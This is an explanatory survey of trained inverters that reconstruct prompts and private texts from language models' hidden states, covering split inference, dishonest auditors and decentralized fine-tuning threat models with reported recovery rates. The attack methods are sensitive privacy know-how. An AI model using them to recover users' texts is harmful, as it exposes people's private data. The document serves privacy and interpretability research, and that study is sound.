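# Trained inverters: reconstructing input text from the hidden states of language models

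## What a hidden state is and what it means to invert one

A trained inverter is a neural network that reconstructs a text from the vectors a language model computed while processing it. These vectors are the model's hidden states, which many papers call activations. Privacy researchers build inverters as attacks, to measure how much of a text a stranger could recover from hidden states that have left a user's device. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, use much the same networks to find out what information hidden states contain. The language model under study is called the target model.

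### From a sentence to a grid of vectors

Most of this research concerns decoder-only transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The sentence "Alice likes Bob" might become three tokens, one per word. The model then looks up each number in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a list of numbers called the token's input embedding. At this stage "Bob" has the same embedding in any sentence, so you can recover the text simply by finding the row that matches each embedding.

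Then come the layers. Llama-3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 of them, with vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens, as Dong, Meng and colleagues note in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector at a position. Both add to it:

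$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the contribution from attention, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution from the feed-forward part. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did much to popularize this way of describing transformers. A token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ is the value of the sum after that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

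In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Alice likes Bob", the hidden states at "likes" can depend on "Alice" and "likes" but not on "Bob". The hidden states at "Alice" are therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "likes Bob" or "owes Carol money". Llama-3 8B computes 96 hidden states for three tokens, three at each of its 32 layers, and only the last of the three at each layer can reflect the whole sentence.

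### One vector or all of them

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) collect the hidden states of one layer into a matrix $H(x)$, with one row for each token of the text $x$. Inversion means reconstructing $x$ from $H(x)$, the reverse of an ordinary run of the model. In the per-token setting, the inverter receives every row. In the single-vector setting, it has to produce the entire text from one row, normally that of the last token.

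Most apparent disagreements in the published results come from mixing up these settings. The trained inverter of Dong and colleagues, given a hidden state for every token, reached a token F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about a thousand tokens. (Token F1 measures, on a scale to 100, how far the tokens of the output and the source overlap.) *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) worked from a single vector and recovered roughly half of the tokens from passages only 16 tokens long. The texts and the scoring differ as well, but the setting is the obvious explanation to check first. A thousand-token prompt supplies a thousand vectors, and each began as the embedding of the token that the inverter has to name. In the single-vector setting, 4,096 numbers must represent a text of any length. Training also shaped the last hidden state to predict the next token rather than to store the text, which is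 why Zhao and colleagues call it an information bottleneck.

### Three routes back to the text

Trained inversion starts well before anyone has a hidden state to invert. The builder runs a large collection of known texts through the target model, records the hidden states, and trains a network to predict each text $x_i$ from its states, by adjusting the network's weights $\phi$ to maximise

$$\sum_i \log p_\phi(x_i \mid H(x_i))$$

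Typically the network consists of an adapter, which converts hidden states into vectors that a second language model can read, and a decoder, which is that second model and writes the reconstruction. The builder doesn't need the target model's weights, only a way of obtaining hidden states for texts of their own choosing. Security researchers call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, which includes the weights. For Rep2Text, training the adapter took seven hours on two A100 graphics processors, after which reconstructing each new text takes no more computation than ordinary text generation. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, describe this kind of training as amortising a search, because the network does the work once, during training, for all later texts.

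Search-based inversion does that work afresh for each text. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, give a plain version, ActInv. It begins with arbitrary input embeddings, runs them through the target model's layers, and measures how far the resulting hidden states lie from the observed ones. With $F$ for those layers and $H$ for the observed states, it looks for

$$\hat{e} = \arg\min_e \mathrm{dist}(F(e), H)$$

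by shifting the embeddings slightly in the direction that shrinks the distance, 2,000 times over. Finally it replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. On ten models with up to 30 billion parameters, precision and recall both came out above 92%, and usually above 99%. Working out the direction of each shift requires the weights, however, and searches can be slow. In the most accurate set-up of Słowikowski and Majewski, recovering one token from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, took 27.5 seconds, or more than four and a half minutes for a ten-token text. Deep layers cause trouble too: Dong and colleagues found that a simple search stalled there and returned unreadable text, and they had to devise a different one.

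The remaining route relies on a theorem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a decoder-only transformer with random starting weights and ordinary training, different prompts give different last-token hidden states with probability one. Such a map is called injective. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, recovers "Alice likes Bob" by running candidate tokens through the model until one, "Alice", reproduces the hidden state at the first position. It then keeps each recovered token in place and searches for the next. On a hundred 20-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token correctly, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. SipIt is still a search, but with a proof that the match is correct. It needs both the model's weights and the hidden states at every position.

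### Why an inverse can exist and stay out of reach

The theorem can hold even though a network's nonlinear layers merge some points in a continuous space. Prompts are a finite set of points scattered through that space, and a map can merge many other points while keeping those apart. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) stress in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost no point in the space of possible hidden states corresponds to a prompt. The theorem runs against an older intuition, found in The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, which argued that nonlinear layers certainly destroy some information because a common one sets every negative number to zero.

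Even when the map from text to hidden state is injective, a trained network still has to learn the inverse. Injectivity means that different texts never produce identical states, but their states can still be very close. Among 100,000 prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the two closest last-token states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. SipIt can handle small gaps because it recomputes the hidden state of each candidate and compares it with the target. A trained inverter that answers in one go has no such check, so it must have learned from examples which slight differences separate one text from another. Those examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Rep2Text trained its adapters on 640,000 passages, while a vocabulary of 120,000 tokens allows roughly 10<sup>81</sup> different passages of 16 tokens.

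Morris and colleagues give the best example, though they worked with text embeddings, which are single vectors from models built for search. They trained a network to reconstruct 32-token texts directly from their embeddings. It recovered many of the words (a token F1 of 67) but got no text exactly right. They then trained a second network to improve the guess by comparing its embedding with the target embedding and rewriting the text, repeatedly. After 50 rounds, with several candidate texts kept at each round, 92% of the texts were recovered exactly. The target embeddings were the same throughout, so they already contained the information that the first network missed.

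Nobody has shown anything comparable for a single hidden state of a large language model. Nikolaou and colleagues write that exact recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient algorithm to future work. They also conclude that when an inversion method fails, missing information is not the reason. This is strictly correct under their theorem, but it gives little indication of whether anyone could extract the information. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about the hidden state, and Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give this caution about their own method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. A good reconstruction also needs careful interpretation, because a fluent decoder can guess part of a text without using the hidden state.

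### Who gets to see hidden states

Ordinary chatbot users never see hidden states, but other parties do when several machines run one model together, an arrangement called collaborative inference. Fan and colleagues describe its simplest form, split inference. A phone or other small device holds the embedding table and the first few layers. It turns the user's prompt into hidden states and sends those to a server, which runs the remaining layers and picks the next token. The text stays on the device, which is much of the scheme's appeal for medical questions or diary entries. But the server receives one hidden state from an early layer for every token of the prompt, so split inference falls under the per-token setting. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) also starts from the exposure of hidden states sent between edge devices and the cloud.

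Such a server may well have the weights. Dong and colleagues cite PETAL, a system in which each server needs access to the whole model to choose which layers to run. A server like that can use any of the three routes. An outside safety auditor, however, might have only the hidden states. Those from deep layers are good indicators of factual errors and of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, so a company might let an auditor inspect them without handing over the model. A dishonest auditor could store the hidden states and invert them later. Without the weights, the auditor can still try to work out which public model the target descends from and run a search on that one. If that fails, the remaining option is to train an inverter. Dong and colleagues present the dishonest auditor as a threat model and report no actual case.

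Interpretability researchers usually have the text already, because they ran the model themselves. They want to know how much of it a particular hidden state holds in a form that another network can use. In the 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues keep only the final token's state from a text of up to 64 tokens, reconstruct the text from it, and then ask a separate model to answer questions using only the reconstruction. If the answers get the topic right but the date wrong, an attacker who wanted the date has failed, but a researcher has learned that the state holds the topic and not the date in a usable form, provided the inverter didn't cause the error.

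### From bags of words to hidden states

This line of work began with sentence embeddings. A model makes a sentence embedding by computing a hidden state for each word and reducing these to a single vector, commonly by averaging. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) reported attacks on popular embedding models that recovered between 50% and 70% of the input words, but not their order. This challenged the assumption that an embedding is safe to share because it is only a list of numbers.

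Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, pointed out that word order matters, since "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" contain the same words but mean different things. They were the first, by their own account, to treat inversion as text generation. They put the embedding where a language model expects its first token and trained the model to continue with the original sentence. On casual chat, this method reached a word-level F1 of 53 to 63, compared with about 40 for a network that predicted unordered words. On Wikipedia sentences, its lead was only two to seven points. Morris and colleagues reported their 92% a few months later. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, later applied the same method to current commercial embeddings. Their best exact-match rate was 47.4%, on health-related instructions of 60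 to 80 characters. They allowed only five rounds of correction and a single candidate at a time, so the drop from 92% doesn't prove that newer embeddings are safer.

Research on inversion extended to the hidden states of large language models in 2024. These can be easier to invert than sentence embeddings because there may be one for each token, with no averaging to remove detail. They can also be harder to invert, because the models are far larger and because, Dong and colleagues argue, hidden states serve the model's further computation, whereas training pushes sentence embeddings to reflect meaning. *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that its simpler methods did much worse on deep layers than on early ones. It therefore introduced Embed Parrot, a small transformer that learns to turn a deep layer's hidden states back into something close to the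 input embeddings, from which the simpler methods can recover the tokens. A year later, Dong and colleagues skipped the step of recovering embeddings. They treated a text's hidden states as a foreign language and used a translation model to turn them directly into words.

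## Inverters that read one hidden state per token

The simplest way to recover a token from its hidden state requires no training. The model's layers only add to the token's input embedding, so part of that embedding may remain in the hidden state after many layers. Anyone with the model's embedding table can compare the hidden state with every row and pick the token whose embedding is most similar.

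### Nearest-embedding lookup

*Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* tested this method under the name Hotmap Embed Inversion. For the hidden state $h_i$ at position $i$, and the embedding $w_v$ of each token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, lookup chooses

$$\hat{t}_i = \arg\max_{v \in V} \frac{h_i \cdot w_v}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert w_v \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of size, which helps because hidden states tend to grow as successive layers add to them.

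Lookup works well on early layers. At the earliest layer tested, it reached a token F1 of 99.94 on ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese and English chat model, and 85.07 on Meta's Llama2-7B. Near the end of the two models, its scores fell to 40.23 and 26.08. Another untrained method, which passes each hidden state through the model's own output layer and takes the top-scoring token, scored slightly lower on those late layers.

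A lookup can fail even when the hidden state still contains information that identifies the token. The lookup assumes that the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as the token's embedding, which may not be true after thirty layers of additions. A network trained on many pairs of hidden states and tokens can learn how the layers have moved the vectors.

### Embed Parrot: from late layers back to embeddings

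Embed Parrot, from the same 2024 paper, keeps the lookup but first uses a trained network to turn each late hidden state back into an approximate input embedding.

A linear input adapter, which is a single matrix multiplication, first resizes the target's vectors from 4,096 numbers to the 1,600 that GPT-2 XL uses. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, then processes the whole sequence, so its output at one position can draw on the hidden states at earlier positions as well. A linear output adapter stretches the result back to 4,096 numbers. With $M$ for the entire network and $w_{t_i}$ for the embedding of the true token at position $i$, training pushes up

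$$\sum_i \cos\big(M(H)_i,\; w_{t_i}\big)$$

Finally, ordinary lookup turns each output vector into a token. Encoder-only and encoder-decoder models of similar size did worse than GPT-2 XL in the middle position. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards fluent text lowered the scores slightly in most cases.

Embed Parrot needs the target model's embedding table for both its training targets and the lookup. The attacker in the paper, a dishonest model provider, could meet this requirement more easily than an outsider.

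The researchers trained one version on layer 30 of 32 in Llama2-7B and another on the last layer of ChatGLM-6B, using a collection of short financial texts. On financial questions from a different collection, the paper's main table gives F1 scores of 65.99 for Llama2-7B and 75.08 for ChatGLM-6B. A later table labels those same numbers as ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap, and gives F1 scores of 62.48 and 69.62. The later table is almost certainly right. In the paper's breakdown of these results by text length, F1 for Llama2-7B never exceeds 65.71, so the overall figure can hardly be 65.99.

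Even the lower figure is more than double what lookup achieved on the same layer of Llama2-7B. The hidden states therefore still contained much of the information that lookup missed, in a form that a trained network could use.

### Hidden states as a foreign language

Dong and colleagues used T5-base, a Google model with about 220 million parameters, to translate hidden states directly into words. T5's encoder reads the entire source sequence at once, and its decoder then writes the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's output at every step.

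T5's encoder normally receives the embeddings of words in the source language, but here it receives the target model's hidden states. These have the wrong width for T5 and represent text in a way T5 has never encountered, so Dong and colleagues placed a projection module in front of the encoder to convert them. They credit this module with a 32.81% improvement in F1 on hidden states from the middle of GPT-2.

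Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the objective from the previous section written out token by token, with its sign reversed:

$$-\sum_j \log p_\theta\big(x_j \mid x_{<j},\, H(x)\big)$$

The network is trained to assign a high probability to each token $x_j$ of the source text, given all the hidden states and the correct tokens before $x_j$. Unlike Embed Parrot's cosine objective, this objective doesn't use vectors from the target's embedding table, so the method works without any of the target's weights.

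For short texts, Dong and colleagues trained T5 for one pass over Instruction-2M, a collection of prompts for chat models. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, put its size at 2.33 million prompts. (Their own inverter works backwards from a model's written replies and uses no hidden states.) The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with hidden states from its middle layer. Dong and colleagues then tested the inverter on unseen prompts from Instruction-2M and on two other collections:

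| Test prompts | Average length in tokens | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-2M | 26 | 61.38% | 96.87 |
| NoRobots | 89 | 13.00% | 65.76 |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 | 0% | 72.90 |

The first row is the main result. It compares well with Dong and colleagues' own search-based attack, even though that attack can use the model's weights. The search exactly recovered 31.73% of short prompts from the same collection, working from the middle layer of Llama-2-7B, but Llama-2 is a different target and may be harder or easier to invert.

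Exact match and F1 together also give some idea of how the errors are spread across prompts. If about 3% of tokens were wrong and the errors fell at random, roughly 44% of 26-token prompts would be reconstructed perfectly. The actual figure was 61%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of prompts. The concentration is stronger on NoRobots. With a third of the tokens wrong at random, almost no 89-token prompt would be reconstructed perfectly, yet 13% of the prompts were. Some of those were no doubt much shorter than average.

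The lower rows combine two difficulties, since the prompts are longer and also come from collections that the inverter never trained on. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the inverter scored a higher F1 on SyntheticGPT than on NoRobots, with prompts twice as long. Dong and colleagues account for the effect of unfamiliar data with Bayes' theorem. The most probable text given a set of hidden states $h$ is the one that maximises

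$$p(h \mid x)\; p(x)$$

The first factor depends on the target model, which the attacker can't change. The second is the probability the inverter assigns to a text before using the hidden states, and it comes from the training data. An inverter trained on general questions will give a low $p(x)$ to a page of code, so it can recover the code only if the evidence from the hidden states outweighs that low probability. Dong and colleagues conclude that an attacker should collect training texts as close as possible to the victim's. For longer prompts, they trained a separate version on NoRobots itself, which has only about 9,500 examples, and this version produced the thousand-token result from the previous section. The same method also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

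### Decoders built like the target

A T5 inverter has to learn to read the hidden states of a different kind of model. Another option is to build the inverter from the same kind of model as the target.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, trained inverters to find out how much of the input text could be recovered from hidden states. They did this to check other interpretability methods, in which researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's hidden states in the hope of learning what that model has worked out internally. If the hidden states contain enough information to reconstruct the input text, the answering model could recover the text and answer from that.

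In the per-token setting, the hidden states of every token at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct served as input to a second copy of the model, which learned to write out the original text. Training used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and adds small trainable matrices alongside them. The training texts came from the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection for research on web search. Training stopped after about one pass because the copy had learned the task very quickly. The experiment was repeated with Ministral-8B-Instruct, a model from the French company Mistral.

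The Llama and Ministral inverters scored 95.46 and 95.88 BLEU on text fragments from a dataset that neither was trained on. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Inverters given only the last token's hidden state scored between 3 and 13. Given all the hidden states, the Llama inverter reproduced the fragment "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" and changed only the first letter, to a capital. Given only the last state, the best inverter named the stadium as "the Emirates Stadium".

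Li and colleagues' results look much better than those of Dong and colleagues on unfamiliar prompts, but it isn't clear why. Li and colleagues used several times as much training text and a far larger decoder, and their printed examples are fragments of about a dozen words. Any of these could explain the difference, as could the match between decoder and target.

In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) think the match is essential. They studied fine-tuning with one model split across several machines. Each machine holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its activations to the next machine. Their attacker runs the third of six stages, so it receives activations from about a third of the way through the model, but it never sees the private training texts.

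This attacker cannot run their own texts through the model during fine-tuning. Instead, they download the public model that the fine-tuning started from, run Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection through it, and train an inverter on the resulting activations. This can work because fine-tuning changes the activations fairly little, particularly in early layers. The inverter has 12 transformer layers of the same design as the target's, followed by an output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. The activations go directly into the first of these transformer layers.

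Dai and colleagues tested the attack on GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B, using four private datasets for each model. ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 80 to 98 out of 100, and BLEU scores from 47 to 90. The lowest scores came from artificial personal records full of telephone numbers and account codes.

They then swapped in six-layer inverters built like Mistral's or Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens an inverter is choosing between. A perfectly confident and correct inverter would score 1. On WikiText, every inverter scored below 3. On the private datasets, inverters whose architecture matched the target model's scored below 17, while mismatched ones scored from 25 to more than 7,000. Dai and colleagues list the need for a matching architecture as a key limitation of their method.

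The mismatched inverters' poor results can't be a limitation of trained inverters in general, because T5 inverted Llama's hidden states well despite differing from Llama far more than Mistral does. GPT-2 XL inside Embed Parrot also did so, to a lesser degree. Both of those designs have a trained adapter in front of the decoder, and the inverter that Dai and colleagues describe has none, which may be part of the reason. The mismatched inverters did very well on WikiText, but what they learned evidently didn't carry over to other texts or to a fine-tuned model.

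### A classifier for each position

All the trained inverters so far let the reconstruction of a token depend on its context. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, argue that this is unnecessary. They ran "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" through GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, replaced "dog" with "cat", and compared the hidden states after the first layer. The states differed a great deal at the fourth position but barely changed at later positions, even though the model had computed those later states with access to the fourth word.

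From this they conclude that a hidden state is mostly a function of its own token, with a small disturbance from the tokens before it:

$$h_i = g(t_i) + \epsilon(t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}), \qquad \lVert g \rVert \gg \lVert \epsilon \rVert$$

When plotted, hidden states from layers 6 and 16 of Llama-3.2 for common words such as "the" and "which" formed a separate cluster for each word, whatever text came before it.

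Inversion then becomes a classification problem. The attacker runs known texts through the model, pairs each hidden state with the token at its position, and trains a classifier to predict the token from that one vector. To reconstruct a prompt, the attacker applies the classifier to each hidden state separately. About 200 examples of each token were enough to train it. When the training texts resembled the victim's, accuracy exceeded 90% at every layer that Luo and colleagues tried in current models.

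The amount of data matters most in deep layers. With one example state for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, choosing the nearest example gave 77% accuracy at layer 2 but only 11% at layer 30. The clusters in deep layers overlap and have irregular shapes, so it is hard to infer a cluster's edges from one point, but a classifier can learn them from enough examples. The classifier's success suggests that Embed Parrot's F1 of 62 may understate what late layers contain. The models and texts differ, but a simpler network did better without using context, so Embed Parrot's objective or its narrow training data may have held it back.

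The classifier can't output a token it has never trained on. One version, trained on Wikipedia text from layer 32 of GPT-2, scored 98% on similar text and 61% on SQuAD2.0, a collection of questions and answers. Luo and colleagues attributed the drop to tokens missing from the training set, which made up about 25% of those in SQuAD2.0. Taken at face value, that would explain about 25 of the 37 points. They placed each missing token after random sequences of other tokens, at random positions, and added the resulting hidden states to the training data. Accuracy on unfamiliar text then rose above 90%. The random sequences also expose the classifier to a wider range of contexts, which may account for the rest of the gain.

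Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who has no sample texts and can make only a small number of queries. This attacker labels the easiest hidden states by their nearest example, uses them to train a classifier, and keeps only the classifier's confident predictions. An ordinary language model then fills the gaps with words that fit the context. Accuracy was above 50% in most cases.

### Typical errors

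An inverter that ends in a lookup produces one token for every hidden state, so its mistakes are substitutions. The wrong token is often close in meaning to the right one. For instance, Embed Parrot turned "People" into "Person". The cosine objective does little to prevent this, because a vector between two similar embeddings scores well against both.

The search-based attacks of Dong and colleagues also end in a lookup and make similar mistakes. In one counselling message, "friend" came back as "boyfriend"; the correct token had only the third most similar embedding. Other errors scattered Russian or Korean tokens through English sentences, making them harder to read. The date "2/2/2017" once came back as "två017", which begins with the Swedish word for two. A reader can at least see that such output contains errors, and often where they are.

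The T5 inverter produced no stray tokens of this kind, but it sometimes left out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a long text. Its design doesn't tie each output token to the hidden state at the same position. The decoder can draw on any part of the encoder's output at each step, so after finishing one sentence it may skip to a later one or stop early, and the result still reads smoothly. The decoder gets little practice in avoiding this, because during training it always receives the correct preceding tokens and never has to recover from an omission. Dong and colleagues point out that the missing sentence may be the one the attacker wanted. An attacker could, however, detect a large omission by comparing the output's length with the number of hidden states.

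One wrong word in generated text can also lead to more. Luo and colleagues trained three transformer inverters that differed only in their starting weights, and had them continue a list of image keywords, "ash thorp octane photo real organic line 3d glowing", from the fourth word. One produced "picture" instead of "photo" and ended with "The 3d Story". Another produced "book" and continued "is real at the University". In both cases the later words fit the mistake better than they fit the prompt. This is only one prompt, and an unusual one, because a list of keywords gives a decoder little grammar to rely on. The classifier avoids the problem because it doesn't use its earlier predictions.

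Several designs handle rare symbols poorly. When a prompt contained a database table, Dong and colleagues' inverter filled the output with the marker that T5 uses for unknown tokens. They attribute this to training data that contained too little text of this kind. T5's vocabulary may also be partly responsible, since it has no token for some characters that are common in code, such as curly brackets, so the decoder can't write them.

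Dai and colleagues tested how well an inverter recovers personal details, using artificial records. They counted a detail as recovered only if every letter and digit was right, ignoring spaces and punctuation. Depending on the target model, the inverter recovered 95% to 100% of birthdays, 42% to 62% of email addresses and 16% to 42% of phone numbers. For Bitcoin addresses, which are long strings of random characters, the best result was 22%. Most failures were near misses, with over 80% of the characters in long strings usually correct. But if each digit of a ten-digit phone number has a 90% chance of being right, the whole number comes out correct only about 35% of the time. Birthdays are short and follow a familiar pattern, which Dai and colleagues think the models had already learned in pre-training.

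The reconstructions mostly kept the ordinary words around these details, with some odd errors. "Say hello to Simona, a professional barber" became "Say say to Simona, a professional parber". The word "Bitcoin" and the @ sign in email addresses tended to disappear.

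## Inverters that read a single hidden state

The classifier that Luo, Yu and Xiao trained can ignore the small disturbance that earlier tokens add to a hidden state. An inverter that has only the last token's hidden state can easily recover the last token, but it must recover all the earlier ones from that disturbance.

### What the last hidden state is for

The last hidden state gets all its information about earlier words through attention, and training favours information that helps predict what comes next. If a passage breaks off after "The ceremony was hosted by", the state needs to encode that a name should follow, and it helps to encode which ceremony this was. The exact wording of the opening is of little use. The model also doesn't need to copy that wording into the last state, because attention can go back to the earlier positions at any time, but an inverter that reads only the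 last state has no access to them.

A single hidden state has enough room to store a short text, so capacity isn't the problem. Specifying 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 270 bits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. The vector could hold the passage more than 200 times if the model used it for storage.

### How Rep2Text turns one vector into text

Rep2Text borrows its design from LLaVA, a system that lets a language model answer questions about pictures. LLaVA converts the output of an image encoder into vectors that the language model processes as if they were words. Zhao and colleagues replace the picture with a hidden state $h$, which their adapter turns into $k$ vectors, each as wide as the decoder's input embeddings. These vectors are pseudo-tokens, which take up positions in the decoder's input as words do but needn't match anything in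 its vocabulary.

The adapter is a two-layer network with a gated skip connection:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u &= \mathrm{GELU}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(h) + b_1\big) \\
[\tilde{x}_1; \dots; \tilde{x}_k] &= \mathrm{reshape}\big(W_2 u + b_2\big) \\
x_i &= \mathrm{LN}\big(W_s h + g_i\,\tilde{x}_i\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

LN, or layer normalisation, rescales a vector so that its numbers have a standard average and spread. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without GELU, the two layers would amount to a single matrix multiplication. When Llama-3.1-8B is both the target and the decoder, and the passage has 16 tokens, $W_1$ reduces the 4,096 numbers to 2,048. $W_2$ expands these to 65,536, which the adapter cuts into 16 vectors of 4,096. The two matrices hold about 143 million weights, nearly all of them in $W_2$.

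The last line is the skip connection. Each pseudo-token starts as a copy of the hidden state, and the network adds a correction $\tilde{x}_i$ to it. The gate $g_i$ is a single learned number that scales the correction. If the target and decoder have different widths, $W_s$ resizes the copy; otherwise it leaves the copy unchanged. The copy keeps the original vector available even where the two-layer network has lost information, and the corrections make the pseudo-tokens differ from one another.

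The number of pseudo-tokens mattered more than the size of the middle layer. On 16-token passages, reconstruction improved as $k$ rose to 16 and got worse at 32, while making the middle layer 16 times wider made little difference. Extra pseudo-tokens can't add information, since the adapter computes them all from one vector, but they probably help by letting the decoder attend to different positions for different parts of the text. Zhao and colleagues therefore set $k$ to the length of the passage and train a separate adapter for each length. This gives the inverter the correct length, which an attacker with one stolen vector would normally have to guess.

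The pseudo-tokens go directly into the decoder's first layer, followed by the embeddings of two text prompts. One prompt explains that the input is a hidden representation and asks for the original text without rephrasing. The other is a question such as "What does this embedding reveal about the input sequence?" The decoder generates its answer one token at a time. Its weights stay frozen in the main experiments, so the adapter alone must learn to convert the hidden state into a form that the decoder can use without having been trained on such input.

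### Training the adapter

As with the T5 inverter, the decoder always receives the correct preceding tokens during training, rather than its own predictions. This method, called teacher forcing, keeps one early mistake from spoiling every later prediction and allows all the predictions to be computed in one pass. It also makes some predictions easy, since a decoder given "The ceremony was hosted" can predict "by" without the hidden state.

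With $X$ for the pseudo-tokens and prompts together, and $s_t$ for the correct token at step $t$, training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} q_t(v)\,\log p(v \mid X, s_{<t}), \qquad q_t(v) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[v = s_t] + \frac{\epsilon}{|V|}
$$

This is the cross-entropy from the previous section with label smoothing. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1. With $\epsilon = 0.075$, the target is about 0.925, and the other 0.075 is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. Smoothing discourages near-certain predictions, which makes sense when the hidden state may contain only partial information about a name or a year. The error signal passes back through the frozen decoder and updates only the adapter.

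The training passages came from Wikipedia articles, cut at random points. Training made three passes over 640,000 of them in batches of 1,024, which comes to fewer than 2,000 updates to the adapter's weights. This run took seven hours on two A100s.

Zhao and colleagues also tried training the decoder. After training the adapter, they added LoRA matrices to the decoder and trained them together with the adapter for another 12 hours. ROUGE-1, an F1 score for single words, rose by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-2, the same score for pairs of adjacent words, rose by 0.05. They concluded that the adapter accounts for most of the performance and left the decoder frozen in their other experiments.

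Even that small gain may not come from LoRA, because the second stage also added 960,000 new passages. In a separate test of the adapter alone, increasing the number of passages from 320,000 to 640,000 raised token F1 by nearly 0.03.

### Half of the tokens

The main result for Llama-3.1-8B comes from an inverter that reads hidden states from layer 10 of 32 and uses a second copy of the model as its decoder. Its reconstructions of 16-token passages scored 0.48 on ROUGE-1 and 0.28 on ROUGE-2. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the topic of each reconstruction matched its source, with an average of 0.91 out of 1. With other target models and decoders, ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.64.

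Individual passages varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in ROUGE-1. Three of the published examples give an idea of the range. (A slash marks a line break, and the passages stop abruptly because each has exactly 16 tokens.)

| Source | Reconstruction | ROUGE-1 | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| species within the genus Conus, these snails are predatory and venomous. | identical | 1.00 | 1.0 |
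| List of shipwrecks in September 1842 / The list of ship | List of shipwrecks in January 1840 / The list of ship | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Qi Yuwu, Julian Hee, Jeanette Aw, Felicia Chin, | , Pierre Png, Chen Hanwei, Felicia Chin, Fann Wong | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The first reconstruction is a complete success, but it is less impressive than it looks because Wikipedia uses this sentence in many articles on cone snails, so it probably appeared many times in the inverter's training data. The last fails by any measure of wording, with only one of four names correct.

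Zhao and colleagues first described their result as recovering over half of the information in a passage. The current version of the paper changes this to "roughly half of the tokens", which is closer to what ROUGE-1 measures. ROUGE-1 gives "of" the same weight as a surname. The shipwreck reconstruction scores 0.80 despite having the wrong month and year, the only details that distinguish the page from Wikipedia's many other lists of shipwrecks. The score can also be too low. The people in the third reconstruction, like those in its source, are all actors known from Singaporean television. Producing that match from a single vector takes a good deal of information, but Felicia Chin is the only one of these actors who counts toward the ROUGE-1 score.

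So 0.48 isn't an estimate of the share of information in the hidden state, and it doesn't mean that the inverter reconstructs half of all passages correctly.

### Repeated correction doesn't help yet

Zhao and colleagues also tried Vec2Text, the repeated-correction method that worked well for Morris and colleagues, on the last-token states of Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens. Fifty rounds of correction left token F1 at 0.31 for Mistral-7B and lowered it from 0.29 to 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B, even though the corrector's training loss had fallen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that differences between last-token states may be a poorer guide to editing than differences between text embeddings. That is plausible, but one failed adaptation doesn't show that correction can't work on last-token states.

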